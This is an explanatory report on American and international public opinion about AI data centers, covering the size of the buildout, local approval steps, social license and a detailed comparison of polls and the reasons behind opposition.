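# Public opinion on AI data centers and the cost of lost public trust for cloud companies and investors

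## What is AI infrastructure, and whose consent does it need?

A data center is a space that houses computers for storing data or running software. Some fit in an office closet, but the disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern "hyperscale" data centers. The University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026) defines these as having more than 5,000 servers and occupying 10,000 to several million square feet.

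"AI infrastructure" here means the data centers that companies build for AI, together with their power supply, grid connections and cooling. AI has made data centers larger because training a model (the long computation that produces it) and running it for users both take very large numbers of specialized chips. The chips turn electricity into heat, which has to be removed. Cooling with evaporating water saves electricity but can use up to five million gallons a day at a single site, while closed loops and air cooling use little water but more electricity. The size of a data center is usually measured by its power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) compares the electricity use of a 100 MW site, which is modest for a hyperscale data center, to that of 90,000 homes.

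### How large the buildout is

The largest AI data center now running is one that Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and they exclude cooling. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but their approximate size is reliable. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites go from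 empty land to operation in under two years.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how much land and money an AI data center can take. Meta announced it in late 2024 at $10 billion. By October 2025 the price was $27 billion, and in July 2026 the company raised it to more than $50 billion for a 5 GW site (Lake, 2026, *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*). The buildings will cover nearly 10 million square feet (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center*). Reports of the land area differ, partly because Meta kept buying. Fortune (2026) counted 2,250 acres plus another 1,400 next door, or more than five square miles. The announced size also calls for some caution, because Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW at Hyperion in 2028, about a third of what Meta has announced for the whole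 campus.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta do most of the spending. They are the main hyperscale cloud providers, companies that run very large data centers for their own services or to rent out computing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined capital spending for the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
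|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The yearly total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of it is not for data centers, since Amazon's figure includes its retail business. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers themselves. So most of the money buys machines that a company could in principle install somewhere else if one town refused it. But the machines need a powered building, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded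 supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI* (Chittum, 2026).

### Who is involved in one project

The company that asks a town for permission to build a data center is often a developer, not the company whose computers will fill it. The developer buys the land, obtains the permits and builds, often to lease the building to a cloud provider. Some developers, most prominently Digital Realty and Equinix, rent space to many tenants at once. *Powerless*, a thesis on Loudoun County, Virginia (de Villa Bourke, 2026), describes private equity firms and asset managers taking growing stakes, and bank debt and private credit (loans from investment funds) financing much of the construction.

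At Hyperion, Meta acts as its own developer. The first landowner, the state of Louisiana, leased Meta 1,420 acres of former farmland with an option to buy, which Meta exercised in September 2025 for $12.5 million, according to Richland Today's *Price tag nearly triples for Meta site* (2025). Meta then formed a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, a New York asset manager, which took 80% of the campus while Meta kept 20%. Meta will rent the finished buildings from the venture on leases with an initial four-year term, and has agreed to pay the venture if Meta leaves. The utility, Entergy, is building ten power plants and 240 miles of transmission lines for the site, at Meta's expense.

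Who loses money if a project stops depends mostly on when it stops. Before approval, the developer loses what it spent on the land option, engineers and lawyers, and the landowner loses a sale. These sums are small compared with the total; the price Meta paid Louisiana for the land is about 0.025% of the $50 billion. Once construction is under way, the lenders and the building's owners have substantial money at risk, and so do local businesses that expanded to serve the project. One charter bus company at Hyperion grew from 40 coaches to 102. Local government also loses revenue. A 1% sales tax on Meta's purchases has paid for bonuses that, according to Meta, exceeded $50,000 for some teachers.

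Ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay the utility for electricity, are the disputed case. If a utility builds plants for one customer and that customer leaves early, someone has to cover the remaining cost. Meta and Entergy maintain that Meta pays. In January 2026, consumer and environmental groups that doubted the guarantee would hold under the Blue Owl arrangement asked Louisiana's utility regulators to investigate; the regulators declined in February. Who would pay depends more on what Meta guaranteed in its power contract than on who owns the building. Governor Jeff Landry, who supports the project, ordered new rules in June to shield consumers from such costs.

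### The approvals, in order

No single body says yes to a data center. The sequence below is typical for the United States, though states differ and steps overlap.

| Step | Who decides | What say the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | Landowner and developer | None |
| Rezoning or special permit | Elected county board or city council | A hearing, very rarely a vote; none if existing zoning already allows the use |
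| Site plan | Planning staff or planning board | A hearing in some places |
| Tax abatement | State legislature for the program; state agency or local government for the deal | Sometimes a hearing, occasionally a vote, often none |
| Environmental permits | State environmental agency | Written comments, sometimes a hearing |
| Grid connection | Utility or regional grid operator | None |
| Power contract | Utility and customer, then often the state utility commission | Comments or formal intervention in the case |

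A land option is a paid right to buy a property at an agreed price within a set time. It lets a developer reserve a site before anyone knows whether the project will go ahead, and neighbors usually learn of it later. Companies also frequently ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, these can cover energy use, water use and sometimes who will operate the building.

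Rezoning is a local government's decision to change what a landowner may build on a piece of land, and it is the step at which residents have the most say. Whether a project needs rezoning depends on the existing code. McElfish (2024), in slides for the Environmental Law Institute, described three routes. A county may allow data centers "by right" in certain zones, in which case staff approve applications that meet the rules. Otherwise, the project may need a special exception or a rezoning, both of which go to a hearing before elected officials. In Albemarle County, Virginia, for example, a house in a residential district is a by-right use, while a private school there needs a community meeting, two public hearings and a vote of the board, according to the county's *Data Center Regulations*.

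Local governments have been ending or narrowing by-right approval for data centers. Loudoun County, which has about 200 of them, ended it on March 18, 2025, and now requires hearings before both its planning commission and its Board of Supervisors (Schneider and Stolley, 2025). Harrisonburg, Virginia, made the same change in its industrial zones. Fairfax County kept by-right approval in some industrial and commercial zones but added buffers and size limits (National League of Cities, 2025). Virginia law now also makes localities require a site assessment before they rezone land or grant a special permit for a project expected to need 100 MW or more (Code of Virginia, *Siting of data centers; site assessment*, 2026).

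A hearing only gives residents a chance to speak. In one rezoning dispute that reached the Court of Appeals of Virginia (2025), the third hearing lasted twelve hours, with 76 people objecting and six speaking in support. Near the end, the applicant withdrew a public park and a $5 million contribution from its offer. The board approved the rezoning anyway, and neighbors sued.

The site plan fixes where the buildings, generators and landscaping go, which settles much of what neighbors will see and hear for the next few decades. NACo (2026), the national association of county governments, describes typical setbacks of 200 to 500 feet from homes and noise limits of 65 decibels at the property line, or 55 in quieter areas. By this stage, whether to have a data center at all has usually been decided.

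These steps take a long time compared with construction. *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), from the Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan and 6 to 9 for a site plan. Done in sequence, those three steps alone take between two and a half and more than four years. Companies that can build a campus in under two years therefore have an obvious reason to look for land that needs no rezoning, and their opponents have as much reason to concentrate on sites where rezoning is required.

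A tax abatement is a tax cut or waiver that a government grants to attract a project. It is fourth in the table but tends to come first for the largest projects. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said Meta had made clear it would not consider the state without one. The legislature then exempted data centers built before 2029 from sales tax for 20 years, and the state added a property tax deal. 李 reports in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心* that the deal's current terms cut Meta's local property tax by 60% if it creates 300 well-paid permanent jobs by 2032, and by 80% if it creates 500. Legislators vote on such programs in public, but individual deals are harder to follow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, only 11 of the 36 states with data center subsidies disclose which companies receive them. Direct votes are rare, though a Wisconsin city approved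 a referendum in April 2026 that gives its voters more say over large tax-funded projects.

State agencies decide environmental permits based on technical limits. In Virginia, a developer needs an air permit from the state's environmental agency as well as the county's approval. In Michigan, anyone installing pumps able to draw 70 gallons a minute must first get approval, which depends on whether the withdrawal would harm nearby streams and rivers. Residents can comment, but if the agency finds that a project meets the limits, it generally cannot refuse a permit because neighbors dislike the project.

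The grid connection and the power contract come last. The utility studies whether its lines and plants can serve the site and what it would have to add. In many states, a utility commission, which regulates electricity rates, then reviews any special contract. Michigan's commission can attach conditions to protect other customers, but it has no authority over where a data center goes or whether a developer may build it. Residents can comment or join the case as formal parties, usually through consumer groups with lawyers. In some states, including Georgia and Louisiana, voters elect the commissioners.

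Clark and Halsey argue that this last stage, getting connected to the grid, is the main constraint on the biggest operators, which prefer to expand campuses they already have and so face fewer local boards. On this view, local refusal falls mainly on smaller developers looking for new sites. That was a reasonable reading in February 2026, and how well it has held up depends on how many projects opponents have stopped since. Either way, the rezoning hearing is not the only stage at which a project can be stopped.

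### Social license and three kinds of lost trust

A company can hold every permit in the table and still face public resistance when it tries to build. Besides legal permits, it needs a "social license", which is the public's informal acceptance. The phrase comes from mining. Writers on the subject usually credit Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome, who used it in 1997, when mining companies with valid government permits were facing blockades and protests from people who lived beside their mines. Nobody issues a social license, and a company finds out that it lacks one only when people start to resist.

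Like mining companies, data center developers invest heavily in fixed sites, employ far more people in construction than in operation, and sell mostly to customers who live elsewhere. But a mine has to go where the ore is, while a data center developer whose first site fails can often try the next county, so one community's refusal may cost the developer less than it would cost a mining company.

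"Losing public trust" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Residents may oppose a particular project near them, in which case the outcome depends on a few hundred people and one local board. Voters may support restrictions on data centers in general, such as a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to approvals) or an end to tax breaks, which also affect companies that never offended anyone locally. Or customers and citizens may come to think worse of a company as a whole, possibly for reasons unrelated to data centers. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta took a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 over a settlement with state attorneys general about teenagers' mental health. In September, Meta's apps still had 3% more daily users than a year earlier.

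## How many people oppose data centers near them, and how fast has that changed?

In August 2025, 43% of American voters said they would support a new data center near where they lived, and 42% said they would oppose it. A year later, 75% would oppose it. Both figures come from Heatmap Pro, a data service run by the climate and energy news site Heatmap, which has asked registered voters the same identically worded question four times. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), the polling firm Embold Research surveyed 2,045 voters for the latest wave, from August 8 to 13, 2026, by texting them a link to an online questionnaire. The margin of error was plus or minus 2.3 points. The share who would strongly support a data center fell from 13% to 4% over the year.

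More than half of the rise came within three months. Opposition rose from 51% in February 2026 to 71% in May, when 55% were strongly opposed, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. It gained another four points by August, only slightly more than chance alone could produce between two samples of that size.

### Other polls that repeated a question

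Pollsters ask different questions, so comparing one pollster's result with another's is a poor way to measure change. Several other organizations have avoided this problem by asking the same question more than once.

The polling firm Change Research has the longest series. In March 2025, 51% of registered voters supported building data centers in their local area and 26% opposed it, according to its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By December, support had fallen to 36% and opposition had risen to 52%. By April 2026, support was about 25% and opposition about 65%. The firm polled 1,520 voters online in December (margin of error 2.7 points) and 2,702 in April (2.0 points). Much of the change in its series happened in 2025, earlier than in Heatmap Pro's.

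The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adult citizens whether they supported or opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in a survey of 1,320 people that ran from June 16 to July 19, with a margin of error of 3.5 points (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026)). Support fell from 21% to 14% over the same period, and the share on neither side fell by about five points. Because support also fell, undecided people making up their minds cannot explain the whole rise in opposition.

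The share of respondents who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October, the news organization POLITICO reported in its *Poll* (2026) less than two weeks before the midterm elections.

The most recent wave was conducted after those elections. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reports a poll of 1,045 likely voters, taken by phone and online on November 15–17, 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points. Opposition was 57%, up from 52% in July, and 35% were in favor. With samples of that size, a five-point rise is barely large enough to rule out chance.

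| Poll | Who answered | Opposed in earlier waves | Opposed in the latest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro, "near where you live" | Registered voters | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 71% (May) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Change Research, local area | Registered voters | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, local area | Adult citizens | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
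| POLITICO, within three miles | Adults | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
| Rasmussen Reports, own community | Likely voters | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (November 2026) |

Opposition rose between every pair of waves in the table. The levels disagree by as much as 25 points, but the direction doesn't.

The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that polls on public affairs, came at the change from another side. It asked whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for particular things, in January 2026 and again from July 20 to August 9. The second survey had 10,548 respondents, more than three times as many as any other poll here that covered only the United States. Kennedy (2026), in *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment*, reported these shares answering "mostly bad":

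| Mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Views on how data centers affect nearby quality of life changed the most, by 19 points. A majority also told Pew they would be uncomfortable if a new data center opened in their area. Most people still don't think data centers are bad for jobs or tax revenue, the two benefits developers usually advertise, but more think so than in January.

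### Polls that asked once

Gallup first asked Americans about local data centers in March 2026, using the same form of question it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In phone interviews with 1,000 adults from March 2 to 18, 71% opposed a local data center "to support artificial intelligence" and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant (Gallup (2026), margin of error 4 points). Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% in Gallup's polling.

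Data centers were the least popular of ten kinds of local development in an online poll of 2,007 adults, conducted from August 8 to 12, 2026. Public First, a polling firm, ran the poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants more data centers built. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reported that 26% supported data centers in their community and 46% opposed them, a net support of −20 points. Power plants and other electric infrastructure were next lowest at +2, while warehouses, which look much like data centers from the road, were at +21. When asked about a nearby piece of land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center.

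Other polls from the summer also found more opposition than support. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found 65% opposed and fewer than one in five in favor (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026)). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of construction, and most would oppose a data center in their own community (Reuters (2026)). TechRadar (2026) reported a Decision Desk poll that put opposition at 69%. CBS News found more people opposed than in favor, but most Americans feel they don't know a lot about data centers (CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026)).

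Nearly all of these people are answering a hypothetical question. Only 23% of Americans think a data center might be near their home, including 8% who know for sure that one is, according to Fortune (2026). The polls therefore come closer to measuring how people regard data centers in general than to counting who would attend a rezoning hearing.

### Why polls from the same months disagree

In August 2026, Heatmap Pro found that 75% of respondents opposed data centers near them and Public First found 46%, in surveys that overlapped by several days. The 29-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain, but some of it comes from how the pollsters asked, as three polls from early 2026 show. Annenberg found 49% opposed in February and March, Heatmap Pro found 51% in February, and Gallup found 71% in March.

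Gallup polled by phone and offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Respondents with no view had to volunteer that, and 3% did. Annenberg polled mostly online and counted people who neither supported nor opposed a data center. It found 49% opposed, 21% in favor and about 30% on neither side. Among respondents who chose a side, 70% in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's were opposed. The 22-point gap between their headline figures for opposition therefore comes mostly from how they treated people without a firm view.

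Heatmap Pro's February result is harder to reconcile with Gallup's. Its voters could also say they were unsure, and 48% were either unsure or in favor, so that option probably explains some of the gap. Opposition in Heatmap Pro's series grew by 20 points between February and May, or six to seven points a month, so a few weeks' difference in dates could account for several more points. Some of the gap may still be unexplained.

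The same calculation for the other polls that published both figures gives a narrower spread than the headlines do:

| Poll (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure | Opponents among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% | about 30% | 70% |
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 3% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | 65% | 25–26% | about 10% | 72% |
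| National Security Institute, June | 65% | under 20% | over 15% | over 76% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | about 28% | 64% |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 57% | 35% | about 8% | 62% |

The three spring polls agree closely, although one interviewed adults by phone, one surveyed adult citizens mostly online and one surveyed registered voters online. This suggests that polling voters rather than all adults, or polling online rather than by phone, affects the results much less than letting people decline to take a side. A proper test would be stronger evidence, since the effects of two differences could cancel out here.

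The share who are *strongly* opposed also varies less, presumably because people with strong views don't pick a neutral answer when offered one. It was 48% in Gallup's poll, 45% in both the National Security Institute's and Decision Desk's, and 44% in Annenberg's summer poll. Heatmap Pro is the exception, with more than 60% strongly opposed in August, and Rasmussen is somewhat low at 38%.

**Naming AI.** Gallup's question mentioned artificial intelligence, which could have raised opposition. Change Research tested this in April by describing data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI, and to others as places that store information and process data. Building data centers across the country was opposed by 55% of voters given the AI version and 51% of those given the other. The difference was minimal for building them locally. Public First found a larger effect when it named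 specific purposes. Among its respondents, 42% supported and 24% opposed more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 31% supported and 33% opposed more data centers for training AI models. (ITIF's press release incorrectly calls the 42% a majority.) Both results would make sense if people already think of AI when they hear "data center", so that mentioning AI adds little, while mentioning banking makes them think of another use.

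In a single April poll by Change Research, 53% of voters opposed building data centers in the United States, 65% in the local area, and 73–74% on property near their home. So a poll about "your area" and a poll about "near your home" could differ by eight or nine points even if opinion were the same.

POLITICO's poll does not fit this pattern, because it asked about data centers within three miles and still found some of the lowest opposition. Its October figure of 50% is near the 46% that Public First found for ITIF in August, and Public First also ran POLITICO's earlier waves. The figures are probably low because the firm usually offers a middle answer, as its ITIF survey evidently did. If so, the doubling of POLITICO's figure since January may include many people who moved from the middle to opposition, and the 72% who did not express opposition in January were not all in favor.

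The highest opposition figure comes from Heatmap Pro, which also tracks local restrictions on data centers, and the lowest recent one comes from ITIF, which campaigns against blocking them. ITIF's pollster, Public First, gets similar results for POLITICO, so its methods explain ITIF's low figure better than ITIF's position does. The National Security Institute regards data centers as essential to the country, but its poll found 65% opposed. Gallup, Pew, Annenberg, CBS News and Change Research published their own surveys, and Rasmussen funds its polls through subscriptions, sponsorships and advertising.

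The polls are less independent of each other than they appear. Embold Research, which runs Heatmap Pro's survey, is the nonpartisan arm of Change Research, so the two longest series come from one polling operation, as do the two with the lowest readings. Gallup, Annenberg, Pew and Rasmussen poll independently, and all but Gallup have measured change.

Overall, between 60% and 80% of Americans who had an opinion opposed a data center near them in the second half of 2026, and a little under half of all adults strongly opposed one.

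### Party, age and sex

Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do in every poll that published results by party, though in most of those polls a majority of Republicans is also opposed. In July, POLITICO found that 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 33% of those who voted for Donald Trump opposed a data center within three miles (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026)).

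| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 75% | 74% | 63% |
| Change Research, April | 73–76% | – | 53–55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| POLITICO, July, by 2024 vote | 53% (Harris) | – | 33% (Trump) |

In Heatmap Pro's figures for August, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans. Pollsters disagree most about independents. Gallup found opposition among independents level with that among Democrats, while Annenberg found it level with that among Republicans. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which may explain the difference if independents choose it more often than Democrats and Republicans do.

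The partisan gap seems to be growing. In POLITICO's January poll, 33% of Harris voters and 26% of Trump voters were opposed, a gap of seven points. By July the gap was 20 points, because opposition had risen by 20 points among Harris voters and by seven or eight among Trump voters. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) described opinion as more negative and more polarized than six months earlier. Data centers now look somewhat more like an ordinary partisan issue than they did at the start of 2026. But opposition also rose among Trump voters, and it should have fallen if Republicans were simply following a president who promotes data centers.

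The evidence on age is less clear. Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, at 70%, compared with 57% among those 65 and over. The National Security Institute also reported intense opposition among young adults. Gallup found 74% opposed among people aged 18 to 34, 73% among those aged 35 to 54, and 69% among those 55 and over, and concluded that age made no meaningful difference. A sample of 1,000 includes few young people, so Gallup's five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Annenberg's 13-point gap is less likely to be, although its margin of error is also wider for subgroups than for the full sample. None of these polls found the usual pattern for a new technology, in which young people are the most welcoming.

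In Gallup's poll, 47% of people under 35 opposed a local nuclear plant, against 59% of people 55 and over. Opposition to a local data center was 27 points higher than that in the younger group and ten points higher in the older group.

In Gallup's poll, 55% of women were strongly opposed, compared with 43% of men. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports somewhat less opposition in the West (63%) and East (68%) than in the South (75%) and Midwest (76%). It found no meaningful difference between city and country, or by income, race or education. Among rural voters, Heatmap Pro found net opposition of 63 points in August, close to its figure for independents. Many of the largest sites, like Meta's in Louisiana, are on farmland, and developers can't count on less opposition there.

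### Is the hostility only American?

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls this opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment", based on a survey the firm ran in 15 large countries that came out in June 2026. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really don't want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026) reports that 26% of Americans wanted more AI data centers built, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria.

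The gap with Western Europe was much smaller. About 30% of people in Britain, France and Germany wanted more data centers, a few points above the American figure. Within the United States, 37% of Trump voters wanted more, compared with fewer than a quarter of Harris voters, so Trump voters were more favorable than the average European. Public First therefore says Democrats are a large part of the reason America stands out.

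Other surveys suggest that Americans and Europeans differ mainly in how many people oppose data centers. The pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries about AI. 63% of Americans thought a data center next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 20% to 30% of people in the European countries (Social Europe). Europeans aren't much keener on data centers than Americans are, but far more of them haven't taken a side.

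Proximity matters in Britain too. *Does Not Compute* (2026), by the communications consultancy SEC Newgate UK, reports a March 2026 survey of 1,507 people. Among those who had heard of data centers, 35% felt positive about them, 20% negative and 38% neutral. Nine in ten adults knew little or nothing about them. Yet four in ten would find more data centers in their area unacceptable even if the country's growth depended on them.

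A YouGov poll of 2,124 British adults found more support, with 69% in favor of new data centers nationally and 56% in favor locally, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Gen Z most wary of local data centres despite UK support* (2026). The youngest adults were the least favorable, with 44% supporting a local data center and 31% opposing one. Cavendish Consulting, another communications consultancy, commissioned the poll. Both consultancies advise companies on winning public support, which is a reason to treat the more favorable numbers with some care. But Focaldata's poll of 1,000 adults also found that the British public wasn't hostile and hadn't really formed a view.

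Opposition can be higher where a data center has actually been proposed. In Potters Bar, a town north of London where a developer wants to build a hyperscale data center, Peeroo and Wolf (2026) surveyed 204 adults and found 62% opposed. The margin of error is about seven points, and the survey covers only one town. Still, even the low end of that range is well above what the national polls suggest, and not far from the results of American polls about hypothetical projects.

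AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe, October 2025* (2025) found that 72% of respondents favored allowing new data centers only if new renewable power is built to run them. Someone who favors that rule might welcome a project that met it, so the figure doesn't measure opposition.

The strongest evidence against an American exception comes from Canada, where three polls in 2026 gave three quite different answers:

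- In March, Abacus Data asked about an AI data center in the respondent's own community. 16% would support it, 34% would oppose it, and 39% answered that it would depend on the details (Reevely and Hemmadi (2026)).
- In June, the nonprofit Angus Reid Institute (2026) found two-thirds opposed in both urban and rural areas. Its question was about a large AI data center "within a few blocks" of home (Western Standard).
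- In July, Leger asked 1,505 people online about development in their own province. 44% were in favor and 42% against (Global News (2026)).

The same effects appear in the American polls. A province is large, and no American pollster asked about a distance as short as a few blocks. Among Abacus respondents who chose a side, 68% were opposed, almost the same share as in the American polls from that spring. Canadians therefore seem about as unwilling as Americans to have a data center nearby, although more of them are waiting for details.

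Australian opinion falls between that of Britain and Canada. In a May 2026 survey of 1,011 adults, 37% supported a data center in their local area, 40% opposed it and 24% were unsure (Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026)). Men were more supportive than women, 48% to 26%. Support declined with age, the reverse of the American pattern. Only 55% of respondents knew what a data center was.

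So Public First's claim holds against Western Europe, and against India and Nigeria by a wide margin, but not against Canada. Its qualifier, "at the moment," also matters because opinion can change quickly. In March 2025, 51% of American voters told Change Research they supported data centers in their local area, and most had heard little or nothing about any being built there. Within about a year, American opinion had turned against them. By then, 56% of people in Britain supported data centers locally, and they also knew very little about them. Britain may not follow the United States, since far fewer data centers are being built there, but support could fall once more towns have proposals of their own.

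## Do people object to the building, to their bills or to AI itself?

Commentators explain the turn in American opinion against data centers in three ways. Some think people object to the local effects, such as noise, traffic, lost farmland or a strained water supply. Some think people fear higher electricity bills. Others think people object to AI itself, and that a data center is the one part of AI a county board can refuse. The difference matters to developers because they can install quieter fans or pay for their own power plants, but neither would address opposition to AI.

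### Burdens on the place

In April 2026, a few weeks after the phone poll in which 71% opposed a local data center, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about costs. Most of the remaining opponents objected to AI. Supporters' reasons were much more alike, as two-thirds gave economic reasons and 55% mentioned jobs.

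Answers like these show what comes to mind when people aren't given a list of reasons. They are weaker evidence of what caused the opinion, because someone who distrusts technology companies may still answer "water" after hearing other opponents talk about it. Gallup found that 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. The difference was smaller between people who worry about the supply and price of energy and those who don't (73% against 65%).

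A Harvard survey that the polling firm YouGov ran in November 2025 also found that energy prices matter less than the public debate implies. Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist who designed it, asked 1,000 Americans how they expected a large facility nearby to affect quality of life, growth, long-term employment, pollution and the price of electricity. He also asked whether they would support four kinds of project nearby, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants (0.37) but below car factories (0.57) and e-commerce warehouses (0.61), according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

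Ansolabehere found that people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. But people who expect higher prices may also expect more pollution and a worse daily life, so the gap may partly reflect those beliefs. When he accounted for other beliefs, the estimated effect of price fell by about half. Perceived quality of life then mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, and the rest, including price, mattered about equally.

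The "three times" figure calls for caution. Quality of life can cover noise, traffic, jobs, pollution and the look of a place, as the Salata Institute acknowledges. People who dislike a project for any reason will probably also expect it to make life worse, so their answers may partly restate their opposition rather than explain it. Ansolabehere's list of possible effects also left out AI, so his analysis could not have detected objections to it. The survey was also conducted before most of the shift in opinion. About 40% of respondents supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

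### The monthly bill

When pollsters give people a list of concerns about data centers, electricity usually ranks first. In POLITICO's January 2026 poll of 2,093 adults, higher electricity prices and the risk of blackouts were the leading drawbacks, ahead of noise, environmental damage and lost jobs. In an April poll for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, 1,003 voters picked their top three concerns. Higher utility costs were among the three for 38% of them, and the strain on local water for 27% (Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026)). In a May poll by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI labs, 67% of voters pointed to rising energy bills.

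To test how much the bill matters, POLITICO's pollster also asked people who were open to a data center in their area whether they would still support it if their monthly energy bill went up. Plautz and Marshall (2026) describe the results for E&E News in *What do people know about data centers*.

| Proposed increase per month | Response among people open to a local data center |
|---|---|
| $10 | Support halved |
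| $25 | 39% still in support, 48% opposed |
| $50 | Almost 60% opposed |

Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, took the steep drop in support as a sign that supporters are less committed than opponents. That seems right, but support for most things falls when people have to pay for them. In a 2023 University of Chicago poll, a majority said they would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but only 43% would pay $10 and 36% would pay $40. POLITICO's question measures how easily a bill increase could turn a supporter into an opponent, but it doesn't show why other people were opposed before anyone mentioned a price.

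Expecting higher bills often doesn't seem to be enough to make people oppose a data center. In the Harvard survey, 66% of respondents thought a data center would raise electricity prices and about 32% opposed one, so at least half of those who expected higher prices were not opposed. Opposition has grown a great deal since then, and bills could matter more now, but no pollster has repeated Ansolabehere's analysis on 2026 data.

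### AI itself

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute tested whether people oppose data centers in the same way they oppose other unwelcome buildings. It randomly assigned 809 American adults to judge one of four facilities that a company might build within ten miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that warehouses were the most welcome, followed by nuclear plants, data centers and landfills.

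Respondents also judged how much the facility would benefit them and their neighborhood, town, state and country. Data centers ranked lowest on local benefits but almost level with nuclear plants on national ones. They were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. In written comments, one in three people judging a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those judging a data center did, and a fifth of those comments were skeptical. Respondents also rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

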